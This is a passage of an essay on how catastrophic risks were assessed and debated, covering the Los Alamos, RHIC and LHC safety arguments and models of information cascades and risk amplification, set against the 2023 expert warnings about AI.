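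A large organisation could have produced better evidence by picking some unimportant systems at random, leaving them unrepaired, and recording what broke in January 2000 and what it cost to fix. The result would have shown how much the other repairs were worth. But a manager who proposed this in 1999 would have been asking the company to deliberately ignore a known risk and keep a written record of doing so.

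## Particle colliders and the evidence from physics and cosmic rays

A company could have tested the Y2K warnings by leaving a few computers unrepaired in 1999, but nobody can run that kind of trial when the feared result is the end of the Earth. Physicists have faced such fears several times since the 1940s, and have responded by working out what the known laws of physics allow and by looking for places where the same process has already occurred naturally.

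### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Some of the American scientists who designed the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world, and something similar might happen in the oceans.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), describes the answer given by Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen reaction to spread, and that one was even less likely to consume the whole atmosphere. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might travel in some more complicated way than their analysis allowed, and recommended further work, but did not calculate the probability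 of a disaster.

A number still appeared in print in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had helped lead the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a key figure in the wartime theoretical work, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

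As far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected the interview, so he probably did say something of the kind. But the number was the risk Compton was willing to accept, not an estimate of the actual risk. The physicists at Los Alamos had a strong argument that the disaster could not happen, but no way to estimate the probability that they were wrong.

### A letter about black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island near New York, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to briefly recreate the hot, dense matter that existed just after the Big Bang. After *Scientific American* described the plan in March, worried readers "inundated" the magazine with mail, Wong writes in *The Safety of Strangelets*.

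The July issue included a letter from Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collisions could create a tiny black hole that would sink towards the centre of the planet and consume it within minutes. His calculations indicated that RHIC was not powerful enough, but he pointed out that they might be wrong. Frank Wilczek, a Princeton physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that the idea was not credible. He then added a danger Wagner had not mentioned, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, specks of a new form of matter. One might worry that a strangelet would convert the ordinary matter around it, he wrote, but he did not find that disaster plausible either.

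On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". The next day a reporter called Brookhaven to ask whether the collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane as it flew past Long Island. *Newsday* reported the call in a story that Held (1999), who worked on one of the collider's experiments, copied to a mailing list. Almost everyone who was alarmed worked outside particle physics, whereas many who gave the 2023 warnings were building AI themselves.

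John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, announced in one statement that there was "no chance" of a disaster and that he had asked experts to report on the subject. The panel consisted of Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strangelets and had already told *Newsday* that the danger was "preposterous". These men knew the physics as well as anyone, but they could hardly come to the question with open minds. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's study of the collider disputes, reports that the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had talked to cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity.

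### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

The panel considered three possible disasters. The easiest to dismiss was Wagner's black hole, which forms when so much mass occupies so small a space that even light cannot escape. Physicists can measure how close an object comes to this with the ratio

2*GM* ÷ *Rc*²

where *M* is its mass, *R* its size, *G* the constant that sets the strength of gravity and *c* the speed of light. At a ratio of 1 the object is a black hole. In their revised report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, assumed that all the energy of a collision ended up in the smallest possible region, and got 10^−22. (They made a slip. The mass and size they chose give about 10^−33, so RHIC was even further from making a black hole than they thought.)

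Vacuum decay would be worse because it would destroy far more than the Earth. Physicists regard empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough disturbance might start a bubble of the stable state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggests that RHIC would fall far short of the necessary energy density, but the panel did not think theory alone could give an unequivocal limit.

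The panel gave most of its attention to strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb some of it. The strangelet would then be positive, but it would capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), an independent study by three theorists at the European laboratory CERN, estimated that if nothing stopped this cycle, the Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

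Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions, all of which must hold for a strangelet to be dangerous:

- strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star;
- very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material;
- a collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump;
- the stable form has a negative charge.

They thought each condition unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter, and small lumps should be less stable than large ones, just as light nuclei are less stable than iron. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. A positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons and sit in the wall of the machine like any other nucleus.

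The third condition looked hardest to meet. A strangelet is a cold, fragile object, and the collisions are so hot that physicists compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. The panel extended a model that fits how nuclei formed in earlier experiments, and estimated that one such strangelet would form in 10^46 collisions. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its planned ten years, so the chance of making one would be about 2 × 10^−35.

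That risk estimate depends on a model that nobody had tested on strangelets. Soon afterwards, as Wong reports, Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus strengthened the theoretical case by calculating that medium-sized strangelets must be positively charged, while light ones would fall apart and heavy ones would be hard to make. CERN's physicists still acknowledged in 2008 that nobody had rigorously proved that a stable strangelet must be positive.

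### What nature has already tried

Cosmic rays are particles, mostly nuclei, that fly through space at enormous speeds. Many have more energy than any collider can provide, and they have been hitting each other and everything else for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, one should have happened somewhere already. This argument relies on much less theory than a prediction of what strangelets would do, and nobody has this kind of evidence for AI.

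It seems most powerful against vacuum decay. A bubble that started long ago and far away would have reached us by now, so every collision in our past light cone counts, meaning every collision from which light has had time to arrive. Piet Hut and Martin Rees worked out in 1983 that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place there. None started a bubble. If a single collision had a much greater chance than 1 in 10^47 of doing so, we would not expect to be here, so the limit on the risk over RHIC's whole life is

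2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

That calculation is for iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays. For nuclei as heavy as gold, the panel's limit was still tiny, at 2 × 10^−26.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this argument in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Even if bubbles destroyed most planets, the few remaining observers would look back on an unbroken history like ours, so our own survival is not good evidence that bubbles are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the rate at which planets formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^−12 a year. This is reassuring, but over ten years of running it is a limit some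 10^25 times weaker than the panel's figure for iron.

The panel assessed the risk from strangelets by looking at the Moon, which has plenty of iron in its surface and no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays. About 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there in 5 billion years at energies equal to or above those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and none turned the Moon into strange matter.

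Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon are not an exact match for those at RHIC because the strangelets they might produce would move at different speeds. RHIC fires two beams at each other, and their motions cancel, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and any strangelet they produce flies on at close to the speed of light, probably breaking up when it hits the next nucleus. To allow for this, the panel assumed that lunar collisions were only a millionth as effective as RHIC's. Dar and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that all strangelets emerge at rest relative to the average motion of the two nuclei. In that case, no strangelets would survive on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

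Dar and colleagues therefore considered head-on collisions in open space between two heavy cosmic rays of nearly equal energy. Such collisions are rare, but a strangelet from one would drift slowly in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a star. The strangelet would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. The gas that makes a star like the Sun fills about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so even very rare strangelets would end up in many stars. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this limit, the team calculated that the chance of making a slow, dangerous strangelet must be below 10^−19 per collision, or 2 × 10^−8 over RHIC's lifetime.

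### 120 deaths

Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He asked whether these limits, taken on their own, were good enough to justify turning it on. One way to judge is to multiply each limit by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives the greatest expected number of deaths that the evidence allows:

| Natural collisions used as a guide to RHIC | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
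|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10^−11 | about 0.1 |
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | no useful limit | |
| Heavy cosmic rays colliding in space | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |

Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of people. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Kent also looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. He thought that applying these rules consistently to the whole human race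 would require a limit of about 10^−15 a year, or around 10^−22 if future generations count too.

These figures are bounds, not forecasts, and Kent noted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but Kent was testing the claim that the limit alone was reassuring, and the multiplication is fair for that purpose.

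Some physicists had made that claim very strongly. In the first version of its report, the panel's limits for the second and third rows of the table were ten times weaker, at 10^−4 and 2 × 10^−5. The panel said these left "a comfortable margin of error", although the weaker one allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent objected, the panel improved its calculations, withdrew the phrase and said it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. It now relied on the theoretical case. Kent did not dispute the science in the new version, but he understood that the government had approved the machine partly on the basis of the old one. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the old version in April 2003.

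Kent later suggested how such capable people could have made the mistake. If dangerous strangelets form at random, then

chance that the Moon survives = e^(−*n*)

where *n* is the number of dangerous strangelets one would expect there over its lifetime. On the panel's original figures, a near-certain disaster at RHIC would mean an *n* of at least 10,000, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be absurdly small. That seems to settle the matter. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, *n* would be only about 1, and the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival rules out a probable catastrophe and says little about an improbable one.

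Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". RHIC would make 10^19 collisions in that time. At their limit of 10^−19 per collision, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), describes ways in which even these limits could fail. The Moon's survival is weak evidence if only collisions of gold with gold make dangerous strangelets. The supernova argument fails if strangelets last for more than a millionth of a second but decay before a star can form around them. A strangelet made at Brookhaven would then have time to start consuming the matter around it, while those made in space would decay harmlessly. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that such loopholes exist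 but called them contrived. They also replied that a loophole in the astronomical evidence does not make strangelets easier to produce. This is their best answer to Kent, but it relies on the theory that the cosmic-ray evidence was supposed to check.

Some physicists defended a more relaxed standard with an "asteroid test", by which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die naturally. He took more seriously the argument that research brings benefits, perhaps including discoveries that save many lives. But that would justify accepting a risk, and the public had been told that the risk was negligible. The American judge Richard Posner weighed costs against benefits in a 2004 book and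 concluded that RHIC was probably not worth it.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border, would reach far higher energies than RHIC. People again feared black holes, this time because physicists had said the collider might create some. In Einstein's theory, gravity between single particles is much too weak to create one. But around 2001 several theorists suggested that space may have extra dimensions, too small to notice, in which gravity becomes strong at short distances. Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, calculated that the LHC might produce a black hole every second if such dimensions existed.

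CERN's first safety study, in 2003, concluded that any such black hole would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had shown in 1974 that black holes should give off radiation and so lose mass, and that the smallest should do it fastest. Nearly all physicists accept this, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate. Wagner seized on this, but Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

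In 2008 Wagner and other plaintiffs asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, encouraged opposition in Germany and Switzerland, but CERN has legal immunity in the countries where it operates. When Johnson wrote in late 2009, no court had ruled on the evidence. Johnson thought a judge who tried would have struggled to find a neutral expert, because every physicist would be worried about either their career or the destruction of the planet.

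CERN meanwhile prepared a new report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) noted that each collision has about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, concentrated in a tiny space. They calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone and about 10^31 times in the visible universe.

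As with strangelets, the simple version of this argument fails because cosmic rays and the LHC would produce black holes moving at different speeds. One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, because it would be far smaller than an atom and atoms are mostly empty space. One made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses this difficulty. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, also wrote the safety report with four others, and that report relied heavily on the paper.

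They began with reasons to think that the problem would never arise. If colliding particles can make a black hole, quantum theory implies that the black hole can decay back into particles. If it did not decay, it would usually carry an electric charge, because the quarks that made it are charged. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both still exist. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be both stable and neutral, but the process that would remove its charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, which would make it decay.

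Giddings and Mangano then supposed that such an object existed anyway and calculated how fast it would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. They expressed this distance in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

- If the distance is less than about 200 Å, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
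- If it is more than about 15 Å, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, long before the ages that astronomers observe.

These two ranges cover every possible distance and overlap between 15 and 200 Å. At each uncertain step, the two physicists chose the worst case, assuming the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

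Giddings and Mangano needed white dwarfs that were heavy and old enough and had weak magnetic fields, since strong fields sap the energy of incoming cosmic rays. They found eight. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who posted a critique within weeks, argued that physicists could not rule out black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed, which might pass through even a white dwarf. He argued that some risk remained, though he did not predict a disaster, and suggested raising the collider's power in small steps. Giddings and Mangano soon published a reply disputing another of his arguments, which used a different model of how black holes behave.

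Johnson noticed that CERN became more certain as the argument moved up through the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". In the safety report this became "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which reviewed both documents, wrote that they excluded "any possibility" of danger. The evidence was the same throughout, and it justified only the careful wording of the original paper.

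### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues, philosophers and scientists at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that a safety report can give only the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Write *X* for the disaster, *A* for a sound argument and ¬*A* for a flawed one. The probability that people actually care about is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*)

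where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(*X*) ≈ 10^−9 + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake.

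One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists make mistakes too, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far greater than the risk on which the argument was meant to set an upper limit.

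The formula's weak point is P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The dispute is about this number, and nobody knows how to estimate it, as Ord and colleagues admit. The one in a thousand in their example is invented. Most mistakes would leave the world as safe as before. The slip in the RHIC panel's black hole figure exaggerated the danger, and the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found weakened a limit without making vacuum decay any more likely. If the chance of disaster after a failed argument is also one in a billion, the total stays at about one in a billion.

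For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backward from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case had only one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument, and recommended that a wider group than theoretical physicists look at the question before the machine started. At a conference their institute held on global catastrophic risks, Mangano argued that the LHC did not pose such a risk.

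Some people objected that by this reasoning nobody should drop a pencil, because no one can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to end the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it might cause harm. The reply works for pencils but is little help in judging a machine when all the described mechanisms contradict well-tested physics.

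Ord and colleagues also recommended making several independent arguments for safety, which reduces the danger that one mistake will be fatal, and they praised Giddings and Mangano for doing so. Kent had warned, however, that astronomical evidence is never fully independent of theory, since physicists need theory to predict how a strangelet or a black hole would behave when it hits a star. Both Kent and Ord and colleagues recommended appointing a second team to challenge the case for safety. Neither Brookhaven nor CERN had appointed such a team, and outsiders like Kent and Plaga had challenged the safety case without being asked.

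### After the machines started

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000, and the LHC began collisions in 2009. Rössler calculated that the world might end a little over five years after full-energy collisions began. The LHC has run at close to its full design energy since 2015, and this has not happened. The warnings did not stop either machine, so precautions cannot explain the absence of a disaster, although they might in the cases of recombinant DNA and the Y2K bug.

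A few decades without a disaster are good evidence against a quick one but almost no evidence against a slow one. In the least favourable case that Giddings and Mangano considered, with a single extra dimension, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, and people today would notice nothing. Physicists still depend on evidence from white dwarfs to exclude that case.

The experiments also tested some of the theory behind the safety case. By 2008 searches at RHIC had found no strangelets. The mix of particles from the collisions matched that expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, as the panel's ice-cube argument required. Ellis and colleagues added that the LHC was even less likely to make a strangelet, because its collisions would be at least as hot and would have fewer protons and neutrons available to form one. The collider scares were very probably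 false alarms, and physicists had good reasons to think so before they switched the machines on, though these were not always the reasons they gave the public.

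## How alarm spreads among experts and in the press

In each of the four cases, people eventually had better evidence than the number of worried experts. In 2023 the public had little evidence besides that number. More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement on the day it appeared, and over 31,000 eventually signed the pause letter. Each new name would add some evidence if every signatory had studied the danger alone, but if most of them signed because others had, the last thousand names would add almost nothing.

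### Why a crowd can stop learning

The standard model of the second possibility comes from the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992). In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, they showed that sensible people who watch one another can all make the same mistake, even if none of them cares about fitting in. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later people learn nothing new from their choices.

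Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to sign a warning about a technology. The technology is either dangerous or safe, and at the start both are equally likely. Each researcher has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They can all see who has signed or refused so far, but not why. Everyone wants to sign if the danger is real and to refuse if it isn't.

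Ann goes first and has only her own evidence, so she signs if it points to danger. Bob can work out Ann's evidence from whether she signed. If she signed and his evidence also points to danger, he signs too. If his evidence points to safety, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose both have signed and it is Carol's turn. Ann's evidence certainly pointed to danger, and Bob's probably did. The probability of two signatures is

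0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) = 0.595 if the technology is dangerous

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) = 0.195 if it is safe

which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. If Carol's own evidence points to safety, she multiplies this by 3/7 and gets 1.3. Danger is still the better bet, so she signs whatever her evidence shows. Everyone after her can see this, learns nothing from her signature, and is in the same position as she was. They all sign. Two refusals at the start would have made everyone refuse, and if Ann and Bob had disagreed, Carol would have had to start afresh.

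A list of 350 names that began in this way is therefore no better as evidence than its first two names, with a likelihood ratio of about 3. If ten researchers had each studied the question independently and all found evidence of danger, their combined likelihood ratio would be (7/3)^10, or about 4,800.

Cascades start quickly. In this example the chance that one has begun is 79 per cent after two people and nearly 96 per cent after four. The chance that it settles on the right answer, where *p* is the accuracy of each person's evidence, is

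*p*(*p* + 1) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²) = 1.19 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 0.75

About a quarter of cascades are wrong, hardly better than the 30 per cent error rate of one person working alone. If 25 people with the same quality of evidence voted in secret, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. A group in a cascade has enough information to get the answer right, but most of it stays private.

### What breaks a cascade

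The people who proposed the model later joined Omer Tamuz to review thirty years of research on it in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). In one of the paper's real examples, patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down.

If people can see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices, the evidence accumulates and the group eventually gets the answer right. A finer scale of choices usually helps too. If a researcher puts the risk at 12 per cent when everyone before her said 15, the others can see which way her evidence leaned. A signature, like those on the May 2023 statement, is much less informative because people can only sign or not sign.

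The order in which people speak also matters. If Ann is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, Bob no longer tosses a coin when they disagree, but follows her. Everyone else does the same, so the group is only as accurate as Ann. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. The Future of Life Institute did the opposite in 2023, when it consulted two of the most eminent people in the field before asking anyone else to sign.

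Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it rests on little evidence, so one new piece of public evidence, even if no better than what each person already has, can be enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again. This makes the model testable. If an alarm wave survives a good deal of contrary public evidence, then either people had better reasons for alarm than they do in the model, or something other than imitation is keeping the wave going.

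### People copy less than the model predicts

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first well-known laboratory test in 1997. They put volunteers in groups of six and paid them to guess which of two urns was in use. Each volunteer privately drew a ball whose colour pointed to the right urn two times out of three, then announced a guess to the group. Cascades often formed, including wrong ones. But *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that volunteers whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, when under the model they never should. Nearly 5 per cent of those whose ball agreed with the cascade also went against it, presumably by mistake, since doing so makes no strategic sense.

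Six people are too few to show what happens next, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with groups of 20 and 40. Cascades formed in every run, but in 297 of 322 runs somebody broke one. That person held contrary evidence 84 per cent of the time. Others could learn from the break, and when the group later settled on a different answer, it moved from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Goeree and colleagues also show that wrong cascades are less common if undecided people like Bob follow their own evidence instead of flipping a coin. At 70 per cent accuracy, the share of wrong cascades then falls from 25 to 16 per cent.

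Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind and found that people copy too little for their own good. The average player went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so. In a working-paper version, Weizsäcker calculated that players earned only 53 per cent of the possible money in situations where following others was the best policy. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on the paper, dispute how he estimated what each choice was worth, so the size of the effect is less certain than the finding that cascades broke in the longer games.

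If researchers behave like these volunteers, a long list of signatures is worth more than its first two names, though still far less than the same number of independent judgments. Open disagreement is worth more still. Someone who speaks against a wave after hundreds of colleagues have joined it probably has contrary evidence, so Ng's public doubts in 2023 were more informative than the 351st signature. (They might also have reflected his commitments in the industry, a complication that the urn experiments leave out.)

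The experiments also leave out reputation, because the volunteers earned money only for being right. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the game, added a version that rewarded people for giving the same answer as the others, and observed substantial cascades. The added version may be closer to a profession in which people must keep working with colleagues they disagree with.

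### Saying what others want to hear

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, the American economist Kuran and the American lawyer Sunstein (1999) propose a theory of public scares that is half about reputation. The theory starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Collisions with deer killed 100 Americans in 1996, but people fear toxic waste more because newspapers write about it often and seldom write about deer. An availability cascade is a loop in which talk about a risk makes it seem more probable, which leads people to talk about it more.

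Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents became alarmed in the late 1970s about buried chemical waste. Suppose two residents say that the place is dangerous. A third privately doubts it but agrees aloud to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth hears all three say so and becomes sincerely alarmed. She would have felt safe if she had known about the third resident's doubts.

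Unlike in the model with Ann, Bob and Carol, some people here are pretending, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments from around 1950, in which many people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room, on Asch's instructions, had just given it. They did so far less often when even one of the others gave a different answer. The manager of a large British Y2K project who expected small effects but did not tell his superiors was behaving like the third resident.

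The theory appeals to sceptics about AI risk. Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians frighten the public with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. But Kuran and Sunstein wrote that campaigns to draw attention to a risk often do good by "overcoming public torpor". They call the people who run such campaigns availability entrepreneurs, a term that covers businesses as well as activists, whether or not their motives are selfish. The Center for AI Safety fits this description because it wanted its statement to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. Andreessen also fits it, since his essay gave readers a memorable list of panics that came to nothing.

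The same pressures can also keep people outwardly calm about a real danger. In one of the paper's examples, a woman hides her worry because she is afraid of annoying a powerful newspaper columnist. An AI researcher who feared extinction in 2015 might have kept quiet for a similar reason. If many did, the 2023 surge was partly people admitting to fears they already had. A sudden burst of public warnings would look much the same whether the fear was new or old, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what people thought in private beforehand.

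It would count against an availability cascade if experts gave the same answers in an anonymous survey as they do in public, because that would mean social pressure isn't distorting what they say. It would also count against one if coverage of a risk kept growing while fewer people believed in it, because the coverage wouldn't be spreading the belief.

### Turning up the volume

A third account focuses on how newspapers, officials and campaigners change a message on its way to the public, more than on what individuals believe. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares society to a stereo receiver. Scientists, agencies, reporters and groups of friends act as "stations" that strengthen some signals about a risk and weaken others before passing them on. The paper lists four features of information that affect how much it is amplified: how much there is,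 how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up.

The consequences of alarm can spread far beyond the original harm. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules and greater opposition to reactors around the world. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide sales of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter. A well-documented danger can also attract little public interest, as radon gas in houses did in the 1980s.

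Kasperson and colleagues thought that an event causes more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because people understand trains, whereas a small accident in a recombinant DNA laboratory could frighten the whole country. Similarly, when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, people assume that the managers are hiding something. Many readers took Hinton's departure from Google this way, and he had to deny it. Kasperson and colleagues also noted that a prestigious source can make up for thin factual content, at least for a while. A one-sentence statement signed by Turing Award winners is a good example.

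They called it a "fledgling conceptual framework", not a finished theory. Its weakness is that it allows for both strengthening and weakening, so almost any public reaction seems to fit. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the question of whether the coverage or the risk itself is being amplified. We can't say that the press has exaggerated a danger without knowing how large the danger is. The framework can't provide that information, and nobody else can provide it for AI.

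Some of its parts can be tested, though. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message about a controversial subject along a chain, and the sense of risk grew as the message travelled. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, examined 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and identified 14 events that stood out from the usual level of coverage. They found that Covid-19 pushed other risks out of the news, so a danger may go unreported only because editors had a bigger story. But Bryce and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have lacked clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened.

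### Coverage and opinion in the four cases

Hardy writes in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that the molecular biologists who led recombinant DNA research started the debate about it, and that the public joined in within a year. As towns began to argue about whether to allow the work, molecular biology made the front pages of local newspapers for the first time, according to Science for the People.

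The press may not have been mainly a source of fear. In *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, Marks et al. (2007) note that few researchers have analysed coverage of medical biotechnology, as opposed to genetically modified crops, but that the existing studies, including one from 1981, seem to show a more positive picture. Still, coverage could be badly out of step with the science. In *Debatten i debatten*, Eklöf studied the Swedish media debate on recombinant DNA from 1977 to 1981, the country's first controversy over genetic engineering. Swedes who judged the danger by their newspapers could have started to worry just as American specialists were becoming reassured.

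A technology scare can fill newspapers and worry ministers without reaching most of the public. Grey goo made headlines in Britain in 2003, but many people may not have taken them in. In a survey the Royal Society commissioned for its 2004 report, only 29 per cent of respondents had heard of nanotechnology. Most of those who could describe it thought it would improve life.

American polls found that the share of people who expected major problems from Y2K fell steeply during 1999, even as coverage of the bug grew. This is hard to explain if more talk simply produces more fear. By then, governments and companies were announcing that they had finished their repairs, and people seem to have paid attention to the content of the stories as well as their number.

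The best-known evidence of worry about the colliders is anecdotal, such as the many letters to *Scientific American* and the reporter's call about a missing plane. These anecdotes show that some people were worried, but not how many.

The order of events is easier to establish than the strength of feeling:

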